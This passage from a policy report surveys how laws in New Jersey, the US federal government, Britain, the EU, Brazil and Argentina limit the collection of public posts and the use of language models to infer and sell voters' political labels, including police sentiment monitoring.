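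Political data products often include estimates of race and religion, which are now illegal to sell in New Jersey. A company that sold a record with such an estimate for every voter could in theory face penalties of more than $330 billion. The ban does not apply to the party recorded in a voter file, because party is not sensitive data and the law's definition of personal data excludes government records.

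The law has no exemption for campaigns. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Bill Moen, told Wildstein (2026) that one was implied, because lawmakers had traditionally exempted data used for political speech. A company that relied on that assumption would risk liability of $50,000 a record, and Wildstein reports in *Confusion persists over enforcement of N.J. data privacy law* that NGP VAN was among the vendors ready to leave the state.

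On 10 July an unnamed official said New Jersey would not enforce the law until the legislature had fixed it, according to Wildstein's *Sherrill administration will suspend enforcement of new data law* (2026). Two days later the attorney general's office said only that it would judge each case separately. The first registration period should run from April to June 2027, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026). At the end of September, the companies were still waiting for lawmakers to change the law.

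The bill would affect the Richmond firm less than it would affect L2. About 28,000 of the firm's million accounts would belong to people in New Jersey, which would put it in the $5,000 bracket, 25 times the cost of running Llama over all million accounts. The firm might argue that it is not a broker. It collects only public posts, which the bill does not count as personal data, and it produces the party labels itself instead of collecting or buying them. Nobody appears to have tested this argument. If the firm also sold a label for religion, it would probably break the ban on selling sensitive data.

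A campaign that labels voters for its own use does not have to register as a data broker, because it doesn't sell the data. The law also makes brokers' data more expensive, which gives campaigns a small incentive to make their own estimates. Open-weight models make this easier.

### Limits on the police

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies, but not private companies, from keeping records "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". A file labelling someone a critic of the government because of their posts would normally fall under this ban.

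However, the exceptions are wide. An agency may keep such a record if a statute or the person authorises it, or if the record is relevant to authorised law enforcement. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so foreign students whose posts the State Department reviews cannot rely on it. This part of the Act does not cover state and local police.

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress close part of this gap by barring any law enforcement agency that takes federal money from buying or using AI that analyses sentiment across a whole population's posts. Congress cannot simply order local police to follow a federal policy, but it can set conditions on the grants that many local forces receive.

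The group argues that police monitoring of posts once had practical limits, since officers could read only so many and early software was often wrong about what they meant. It says better models remove those limits and let police look for viewpoints before anyone has done anything wrong. The group also notes that Freedom House, which rates countries' freedoms, lowered the United States' internet freedom score in 2025, partly because of federal plans for AI monitoring.

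Police could reply that the ban would deprive them of warnings of violence. People openly discussed attacking the US Capitol before 6 January 2021, and a Senate committee's staff report in 2023 criticised the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for failing to act on what was visible online. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes tools that label posts "positive, negative, or threatening", so a broadly worded ban on sentiment analysis could also prohibit software that detects only threats.

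This is a good reason to word the ban carefully, but a weaker reason to reject it. The agencies had received specific warnings before the attack, so they failed mainly in how they responded. Scanning everyone would also flag mostly innocent people, because so few people plan violence. If 10 in a million people were planning violence, software that correctly classified 99% of them and 99% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Congress could allow searches for explicit threats while forbidding scores for attitudes to the police, immigration or the president.

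The proposal would also not cover some of the cases that most resemble political persecution. ICE analysts worked from a list of names when they investigated pro-Palestinian activists, so a ban limited to population-wide analysis would not have stopped them from doing the same work with AI.

### Britain's exception for political parties

British law, like EU law, treats political opinions as special category data, but the Data Protection Act 2018 gives registered political parties an exception. They may process people's political opinions without consent when necessary for their political activities, including campaigning, fundraising, surveys and casework. A party cannot use the exception if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and it must stop processing a person's data within a reasonable time if that person objects in writing.

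Britain's electoral register does not record anyone's party, so parties have long sent volunteers to ask people how they vote. The same exception could cover a party that used a language model to label voters from their posts, but the party would still have to show that the labelling was necessary, treat people fairly and tell them about it. A company that made such a list on its own behalf and sold it could not use the exception. Letting people object in writing is the sort of safeguard that Spain's law lacked, though it helps only those who know that a party is profiling them.

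The exception does not cover other sensitive facts. In January 2021, Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, told members of Parliament that the Conservative Party had lacked a legal basis for holding estimates of voters' ethnicity. The party had bought the estimates, which were based on the names of about 10 million people, and had since deleted them. As in New Jersey, the rules were stricter about ethnicity than about politics.

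The previous Conservative government wanted to give campaigns more freedom. Its data protection bill included "democratic engagement" in a list of purposes for which an organisation would no longer have to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it used. The bill lapsed when the prime minister called the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a similar list, with purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, but left out democratic engagement. It kept the parties' existing exception and let ministers add new kinds of special category data.

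### Brazil and Argentina

In Latin America too, *Mi Privacidad es mi Voto* ("My Privacy Is My Vote") connects data protection with fair elections. Giandana Gigena, Pisanu and Sampieri (2026) wrote it for the digital-rights group Access Now. Brazil and Argentina both give political opinions the special protection that American states do not give them.

Brazil's general data protection law lists political opinion and membership of political organisations as sensitive data. Its rules for sensitive data also cover any processing that reveals such facts, including inferring a party label, if it could harm the person. EU law covers inferred labels whether or not they could cause harm. Fines under the Brazilian law can reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per breach. A separate electoral law bans the sale of lists of electronic addresses, which makes inferred labels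 harder to use. The data protection law largely exempts public security and criminal investigations.

Argentina's law, passed in 2000, has stricter wording. It forbids anyone to create files that "directly or indirectly" reveal sensitive data, including political opinions, although parties may keep lists of their members. A database of party labels inferred from posts about football would fit that description well. But the law set the maximum fine at 100,000 pesos, and inflation and devaluation cut its value from $100,000 at the time to less than $100 by 2025.

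Argentina has also moved towards more monitoring. In July 2024 the security ministry ordered the creation of an AI unit whose tasks include patrolling open social networks. The order does not list labelling people's politics as a task, but it gives officials a reason to collect the posts they would need to do so.

### Whom each law can reach

Political profiling can involve a collector who gathers the posts, a profiler who labels them, someone who uses the labels, and the company that published the model. The table shows the main legal limits on the first three.

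| Place | Collecting public posts | Inferring a party | Using the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Needs a legal basis | Usually needs explicit consent | Banned for targeting online political ads |
| United Kingdom | Needs a legal basis | Usually needs explicit consent, except for parties | Parties may campaign with them |
| United States | Mostly platforms' own rules | Mostly lawful, with opt-outs in some states | Limits on some uses, such as reports for employers |
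| Brazil | Needs a legal basis | Restricted if it could cause harm | Selling electronic address lists is illegal |
| Argentina | Needs consent or another legal ground | Files revealing political opinions are illegal | Same ban |

None of these places makes the publisher of a model generally responsible for what others do with it. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for instance, concerns catastrophes such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 140 times the estimated number used for Llama-3.1-8B. A legislature could give publishers more duties, and companies such as Meta are easy to find, but new duties would affect only future releases.

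Profilers have the same legal position whether or not they use open-weight models, but with open weights investigators have no provider's records to consult. This matters most in Europe, Brazil and Argentina, where labelling users by their politics can itself be illegal, and less in most of the United States, where it may not be an offence.

Using an open-weight model does not make the collector of the posts easier or harder to find, because that depends on the platform the posts came from. Companies that sell the labels still need customers, contracts and payments, so New Jersey's registration rules would work much the same whichever model a broker used.

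People who use the labels often have to act where others can see them, as when a campaign sends a message, an employer dismisses someone or an official refuses a visa. The act is visible, although the use of a model may hide the reason for it. Whether the act is illegal varies considerably by jurisdiction. The main US federal law against job discrimination covers race and religion but not politics. California forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities, and British workers can, from their first day in the job, challenge a dismissal over their political opinions.

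A government that uses its own computers to label its citizens' political views may be beyond the reach of all these laws. It can exempt its security services, as several democracies already do, or ignore its own rules. Even if the model's publisher is in a country with independent courts, a ruling there would not remove the model from the government's computers.
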